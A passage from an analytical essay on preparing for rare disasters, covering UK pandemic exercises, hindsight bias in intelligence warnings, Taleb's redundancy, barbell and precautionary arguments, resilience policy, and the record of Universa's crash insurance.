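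A minister told the House of Lords that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase of Pegasus, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). In the same debate, Baroness Finn pointed out that an exercise held on separate days, weeks apart, cannot reproduce how relentless and exhausting a real pandemic is. Lord Scriven said that local emergency groups now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 of these groups had complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources after an earlier, smaller exercise.

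The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and has promised the full findings for winter 2026. The early findings are in the strategy published in March, which replaces one from 2011 that covered only influenza. The UK government (2026) says decision-making roles and guidance need to be clearer, particularly for local services. Exercise Shipshape, which Britain held during the SARS outbreak in 2003, had already led to calls for clearer roles, along with contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity.

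The new strategy responds to the main criticism in Hallett's report by requiring plans for all five main ways that a disease can spread: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The government says around £1 billion of health protection spending backs it. But the National Risk Register's worst case for an unmitigated respiratory pandemic is still a single scenario with 840,000 deaths, close to the 2019 figure. Britain's health security agency published a wider set of scenarios in June 2026, including one in which dengue-carrying mosquitoes settle in London. Xinhua's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026) reports the agency's warning that these are plausible worst cases, not predictions.

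In November 2026 a House of Lords committee was still critical of emergency planning in general and complained that ministers are "squeamish" about telling the public about threats, according to Harding's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the committee wants regular tests that involve several sectors at once and a single national strategy within six months.

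### The warnings that nobody remembers

All of these cases come from inquiries into disasters that happened, so they give a biased picture of how reliable warnings are. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged this by quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, since there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands.

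Suppose there were 100,000 warnings and one was right. An analyst who kept the right one and dismissed 99 percent of the others would still have about 1,000 left. An investigator who works back from the attack will find the right one quickly and wonder how anybody missed it.

TEPCO's executives could make a similar defence. The seismologists whose assumption led to the 15.7-metre estimate had rated their confidence in that assumption as fairly low, and other experts disagreed with them. The defence is weaker than the intelligence agencies', because the company had one alarming estimate, not 100,000, and because other operators on the same coast had left a wider margin or acted on a new estimate. But Onagawa is famous partly because a large wave did come, while engineers who insisted on higher sites where none came get little attention.

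Acting on a false alarm can do harm too. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed one American soldier, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. In 2009 Britain bought vaccines and protective equipment for another swine flu that turned out to be mild. Hallett thinks this experience gave the government a false sense of security. The new British strategy accepts that responding early will sometimes mean reacting strongly to outbreaks that would have died out anyway.

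Claims about what a different decision would have achieved are also uncertain. Hallett's inquiry later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. In the Lords debate on Pegasus, the former minister David Blunkett objected that this figure relied on modelling he considered discredited.

A fairer way to judge warnings is to check how much of an old list came true. In July 1995 the US intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as particularly vulnerable. Six years later al-Qaeda hijacked airliners, destroyed the World Trade Center a few streets from Wall Street, and sent a plane towards Washington to hit the Capitol or the White House. It did not attack power grids or sports arenas. An official who believed the whole estimate in 1995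 would have had to protect every target on the list, and stronger cockpit doors would have competed for money with stadium security.

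## Preparing without knowing what will happen

Nobody could have protected every target on the 1995 list. Taleb prefers to start with whoever is at risk rather than with the threat. He advises people and institutions to limit how much they can lose, so that they survive even if nobody foresaw the event.

### Redundancy and capped losses

Taleb ends his 2008 essay with rules for decisions that he thinks statistics cannot safely guide. One is to avoid optimization and "learn to love redundancy". A bank that optimizes holds only as much capital as its model requires, so an error in the model can wipe it out. Someone who keeps spare cash under a mattress earns nothing on it but is harder to ruin. Taleb compares redundancy to an option, which costs money to hold and may be worth nothing until its owner needs it.

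In the 2009 paper attached to his testimony, Taleb adds that idle cash can pay for itself, because its owner can buy assets cheaply after a crash. Borrowing to invest, the opposite of redundancy, raises profits in ordinary years but creates a level of loss from which the borrower cannot recover.

Another rule is to avoid predicting payoffs from rare events, though not ordinary payoffs. A publisher can reasonably forecast the sales of a typical book but should not stake the firm on a forecast of how many copies a bestseller will sell.

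When rare events would bring losses, Taleb recommends capping those losses, which he calls "clipping tails". Suppose an insurer's claims above $1 million follow a power law, and the insurer does not know whether the tail exponent, alpha, is 1.5 or 1.2.

| Average payment on claims above $1 million | Alpha 1.5 | Alpha 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Cap of $2 million per claim | $1.59 million | $1.65 million |

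A modest error in alpha doubles the average payment without the cap but changes it by 4 percent with the cap. The cap does not limit how often claims arrive, and Taleb notes that many capped claims together can be almost as dangerous as one uncapped claim.

A cap on insurance payouts also shifts losses to the policyholder without reducing them. If a flood does $50 million of damage to a factory with a $2 million policy, the owner bears the other $48 million. Contracts can limit an insurer's losses, but a society can limit its total losses only by changing what it builds and does.

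### The barbell

Taleb's "barbell" strategy applies the same idea to savings. The investor puts most of the money into something extremely safe, such as US Treasury bills (short-term loans to the government), and a small part into very speculative investments, with nothing in between. With 90 percent in bills and 10 percent in start-ups, the investor can lose at most 10 percent, while one success could return many times the amount invested in it. A portfolio of medium-risk investments might fluctuate just as much and still lose everything. The floor under this barbell, meaning the least the investor can end up with, is 90 percent of the money. Taleb's 2009 formula would put it at 10 percent, which is the maximum loss.

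This safety can be expensive. If bills pay 3 percent a year and shares return 8 percent on average, the speculative tenth has to earn 53 percent a year for the barbell to match shares. The strategy also relies on judging correctly which assets are safe. In 2022 US consumer prices rose by about 8 percent, far more than Treasury bills paid, so the safe part lost buying power.

### The precautionary principle

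An investor who loses a speculative stake can start again, but some harms leave no second chance. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, which Taleb wrote with four colleagues in 2014, limits the principle to harms that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as human extinction. In such cases, the paper requires whoever proposes an action to show with near certainty that it is safe, and holds that no expected benefit can outweigh the risk. For other risks, it accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

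Part of the argument is that small risks add up when repeated. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks acceptable once, but someone who takes it 6,900 times has about an even chance of ruin, and someone who keeps taking it forever is certain to be ruined. Ruin is not certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 5,000.

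The other part of the argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the loss is infinite and any chance of it outweighs any finite gain. An infinite loss helps a planner no more here than it did in Weitzman's theorem. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), Steven Novella imagines an experiment that could give the world cheap fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would take the chance. The expected number of deaths is less than 0.01, counting only people now alive.

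Taleb and his colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops but would judge small-scale nuclear power by its costs and benefits. They argue that a meltdown damages a region, while modified plants can cross with wild ones and spread irreversibly. They also contrast genetic engineering with traditional breeding, in which harmful varieties tend to die out locally before they can spread.

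Biologists and science writers attacked this part most. Novella argues that ecosystems usually settle into a new balance after a disturbance, as they do after invasive species arrive, and that a ban also has risks, since the world must still grow enough food. The Parrott Lab, a crop-genetics group at the University of Georgia, accuses the paper of ignoring biological constraints. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, objects that "genetically modified" is not a coherent category, because the products have no common feature. On the project page for *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues reply that they mean transgenics, crops that carry transferred genes, which they consider a distinct class of risk.

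Taleb's broader reply is that biologists have no special authority here, just as nobody asks a probability expert who studies roulette whether he is also a carpenter. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, said he liked this argument (Gelman (2015)). But the expert can calculate the odds only because a carpenter made the wheel even. Whether a modified gene could spread ruin likewise depends on how genes spread, which is a question for biologists.

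Farmers have grown genetically modified crops commercially for about 30 years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials (here, years), this record shows only that the yearly risk is below about 10 percent. Any much lower estimate has to come from an understanding of the plants.

### Barth and Schreft's resilience principle

Barth and Schreft also start from the premise that nobody can prevent black swans, but they would have governments do much of the preparing. They define resilience as the ability to withstand a shock without damage that compromises viability, and they use "cliff" for the point beyond which a system can no longer function. They think markets supply too little resilience, because nobody can price insurance against an event that nobody has conceived of, and because a firm that protects itself gets less for its money if the firms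 around it are weak.

Under their resilience principle, policies should be adaptable, universal and systemic. An adaptable policy adjusts to changing conditions, as far as possible without a new decision. A universal policy covers nearly everyone, so that risky business cannot simply move to firms outside the rules. A systemic policy keeps the essential functions of the whole system running but lets individual firms fail. They compare this approach to building codes for a region where engineers do not know where the fault lines are.

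| Type of policy | What it does | Existing example | What Barth and Schreft suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stabilizer | Responds to set indicators without waiting for officials | Trading halts when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day | Limit banks' dividends automatically when credit contracts sharply |
| Buffer | Stores liquid funds in good times for use in bad ones | Bank capital requirements | Require savings from every company with limited liability |
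| Backstop | Provides public support when everything else has fallen short | Deposit insurance, the seed vault in Svalbard | Find more backups for critical digital systems |

Under the proposed universal buffer, a company would save 1 percent of its profits in the first year and raise that rate by one percentage point in each later profitable year, up to some maximum. Barth and Schreft suggest using gross profit, which is harder to manipulate. A shop whose gross profit is 30 percent of sales would save about two months' sales over ten good years. By the tenth year, though, it would be paying in 3 percent of its sales, which is the entire net profit of many shops. The maximum therefore matters a great deal, but Barth and Schreft do not specify it.

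Taleb would probably object more to the backstops. In 2011 he told Congress that institutions should handle their own risks and pay for their own mistakes, and that bank managers have too much to gain from risks whose losses fall on others. Barth and Schreft call it farfetched that firms would take large risks to profit from a future bailout. They think firms copy their competitors for fear of falling behind. Yet they partly agree with Taleb, since they say the universal buffer would offset some of the risk-taking that government backstops encourage.

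### Noticing and answering novel risks

Buffers give an organization time, but somebody still has to notice the trouble and decide what to do. Robert Kaplan, Herman Leonard and Anette Mikes, who study risk management, give advice on this in *The Risks You Can't Foresee* (2020). According to NC State's summary, *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, a novel risk may be an event beyond a firm's imagination, a coincidence of routine breakdowns, or a disaster so large and fast that it overwhelms every plan.

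Because nobody can list such risks in advance, firms should watch for anomalies and give someone with few daily duties the job of "chief worry officer". At the phone maker Nokia, staff had to report any unusual event in the supply chain to one senior vice-president. A small fire at a Philips semiconductor plant in March 2000 looked unimportant, but the vice-president investigated, realized it could disrupt more than 5 percent of Nokia's annual production, and quickly assigned a team to it.

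When a crisis allows some time, Kaplan and his co-authors recommend a central team that includes members from different functions and levels and has someone other than its leader run the discussions. If the crisis is urgent or far from headquarters, they would let local staff decide. A US adventure travel company, for instance, replaced its American guides with local experts, who could respond faster to political trouble and extreme weather. In either case, the aim is a good enough decision, made soon and revised as its effects become clear.

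Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *Novel Risks*, propose setting up such teams before anyone knows what they will face. *Novel Risks* also warns that routine risk management can delude managers into thinking they have dealt with their risks, a criticism similar to Taleb's of risk models. But *Novel Risks* also recommends scenario planning. A risk officer at Swissgrid, a Swiss electricity company, follows disasters elsewhere, such as the cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk, and asks a working group to plan for something similar.

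The evidence for all this advice is a set of company stories. The Nokia story leaves out how many harmless fires Nokia's vice-president investigated and what those investigations cost.

### What crash insurance has paid

Taleb's approach has a longer public record in financial markets. Universa Investments, a hedge fund firm that Mark Spitznagel founded in 2007 and Taleb advises, sells protection against crashes, mostly by buying options that gain value when share prices plunge. Its clients accept small losses in ordinary times, which the industry calls the "bleed", in return for large gains in a crash.

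Universa's funds rose by 65 to 115 percent in October 2008, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Taleb and his Black Swan funds have stellar performance* (2008). InvestmentNews' *Black swan manager returning 23%, anticipating bear market* gives a return of about 115 percent for all of 2008. Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) reports a gain of 3,612 percent in March 2020, when COVID-19 hit the markets. In April 2025, when changes in US tariff policy shook markets, one of the fund's investors put the return at 100 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*.

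Universa calculated its 3,612 percent return for March 2020 on the capital its positions required that month, which was only part of a client's stake. Spitznagel told clients that a portfolio with 96.7 percent in the S&P 500 and 3.3 percent in Universa would have broken even that month, while the index fell 12.4 percent. That took a gain of only about 360 percent on the 3.3 percent stake, which implies that the required capital was about a tenth of the stake. If the whole stake had grown 37-fold, the portfolio would have more than doubled.

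Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* reports that rivals complained about this method of calculating returns. It resembles working out the return on fire insurance from only the premium for the month of the fire. Universa replies that what matters is the effect on the client's whole portfolio. It told clients in January 2023 that a portfolio with 98 percent in the S&P 500 and 2 percent in Universa would have grown by 11.8 percent a year over 15 years, compared with 9.6 percent for the index alone. At those rates, $100 would have become about $530 instead of about $395.

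That is a large benefit, but the calculation comes from the seller and assumes that the client rebalanced every quarter, adding money to the hedge after losses and moving gains into shares. Another client letter implied a smaller advantage. The 15 years also included 2008 and 2020, and a record from 1990 to 1999 would have looked very different.

### How often a crash has to come

Suppose crash insurance costs 0.5 percent of a portfolio a year and pays 10 percent of the portfolio in a crash. Twenty years of premiums add up to one payout, so the buyer breaks even if a crash comes every 20 years.

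| Years between crashes | Premiums paid | Payout | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | +5% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 10% | −10% |

Compounding improves these terms, because an investor who loses less has more money left to grow. If shares gain 8 percent in an ordinary year and fall 30 percent in a crash, the insured investor earns 7.5 percent in ordinary years and loses 20.5 percent in the crash. That investor still ends up ahead if crashes are up to 28 years apart. This supports Spitznagel's argument that insurance can raise long-run growth even when the payouts only cover the premiums.

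The buyer still needs to know how often crashes happen. Five crashes in a century average one every 20 years, but if crashes are independent and equally likely every year, five are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 9 years to one every 62. The break-even point falls well inside that range, so the buyer cannot tell from the record whether the price is fair.

Bloomberg reports that sceptics, including Cliff Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR, think continually renewing the options costs too much over the long term. Universa puts its average cost at about 1.7 percent of the protected portfolio a year, according to a person who heard its sales pitch. In Spitznagel's example, the payout in March 2020 was about 12 percent of the portfolio, so clients would need a payout of that size about every seven years to cover the cost. Option sellers also want a profit, so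 buyers profit on average only if sellers underestimate crashes. Universa's record suggests that sellers did so between 2008 and 2022, though two large crashes are a small sample.

Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses the buyer money on average, as most house insurance does. Insurance against a market crash is worth the most to people who would have to sell during one, because they cannot wait for prices to recover.

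The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest US public pension fund, dropped its hedge with Universa just before the 2020 crash. According to Financial Advisor's *CalPERS Forfeited a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*, the hedge would have paid more than $1 billion, and CalPERS had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on crash protection. CalPERS kept a smaller hedge with another manager, LongTail Alpha, until the end of March. Financial Advisor reports that the smaller hedge made several hundred million dollars, but Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* puts the final payout at $150 million to $175 million.

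Ben Meng, the chief investment officer, blamed high costs and said the hedges could not grow large enough to matter. He also said CalPERS had better alternatives and that these had worked better in the crash (Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*). Taleb answered in Institutional Investor's *CalPERS' Abandoned Tail Hedge Starts a War of Words* that such a large portfolio needs as many kinds of hedge as it can find, and that "getting rid of hedges makes no sense".

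Meng's point about size is strong. CalPERS had more than $370 billion, so $1 billion was less than 0.3 percent of the fund, and would have covered under 3 percent of the damage if the fund had lost a tenth of its value. That is an argument against a hedge this small, but not against hedging in general. The timing also illustrates a practical weakness of Taleb's approach. The experiments on repeated choices found that people soon tire of accepting a small sure loss to avoid a rare large one, and to a new manager who inherits years of such losses, the hedge is an obvious cost to cut.

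### How large a buffer?

An investor who has borrowed nothing and put 10 percent of their money at risk does not need to know what might destroy that 10 percent. A power grid, a hospital or a coastal town cannot limit its losses as precisely, so it relies on spare capacity, and someone has to decide how much to keep.

Taleb's own example shows how hard it is to know how much to prepare for. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs experienced 24 times the average daily transaction volume, and he asks whether 29 times would have "blown up the system". An engineer who wants to prevent that has to decide whether to build for 29, 50 or 100 times the average. Barth and Schreft face the same choice, since they concede that policymakers may not know where the cliff is.

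How much safety the extra capacity adds depends on the tail exponent, which planners rarely know. The design height of a sea wall, such as the one at Fukushima, is also a scenario expressed as a number, even if the engineers never describe it in words.

Crash insurance also assumes a particular scenario. Most tail-risk strategies paid out little in 2022 because they protected against a sudden plunge, and share prices instead fell gradually as central banks raised interest rates.

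Taleb could reply that measuring fragility takes less foresight than predicting events. Nobody knows when the next earthquake will come, but anyone can see that a coffee cup on a table is more likely to break than a cushion. He also argues that people can often tell whether a black swan would help or hurt them. A biotech company has more to gain from surprises, while a bank has more to lose. His 2012 stress-testing method measures how fast losses accelerate and doesn't require estimating probabilities.

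This reply works well for comparing how fragile two things are. A nuclear plant with its generators in the basement is more fragile to flooding than one with a generator on a hill, whatever the height of the next wave. But someone has to think of flooding to make the comparison. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, looked fragile only to a tester who checked what would happen if interest rates rose.

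A planner who measures fragility still needs a list, but it can be a list of stresses, such as a loss of power, staff or funding, or a large price move in either direction. Such a list is much shorter than a list of events and changes more slowly. A hospital can plan for a power cut without naming the cause, but it still has to decide how many days of fuel to store.
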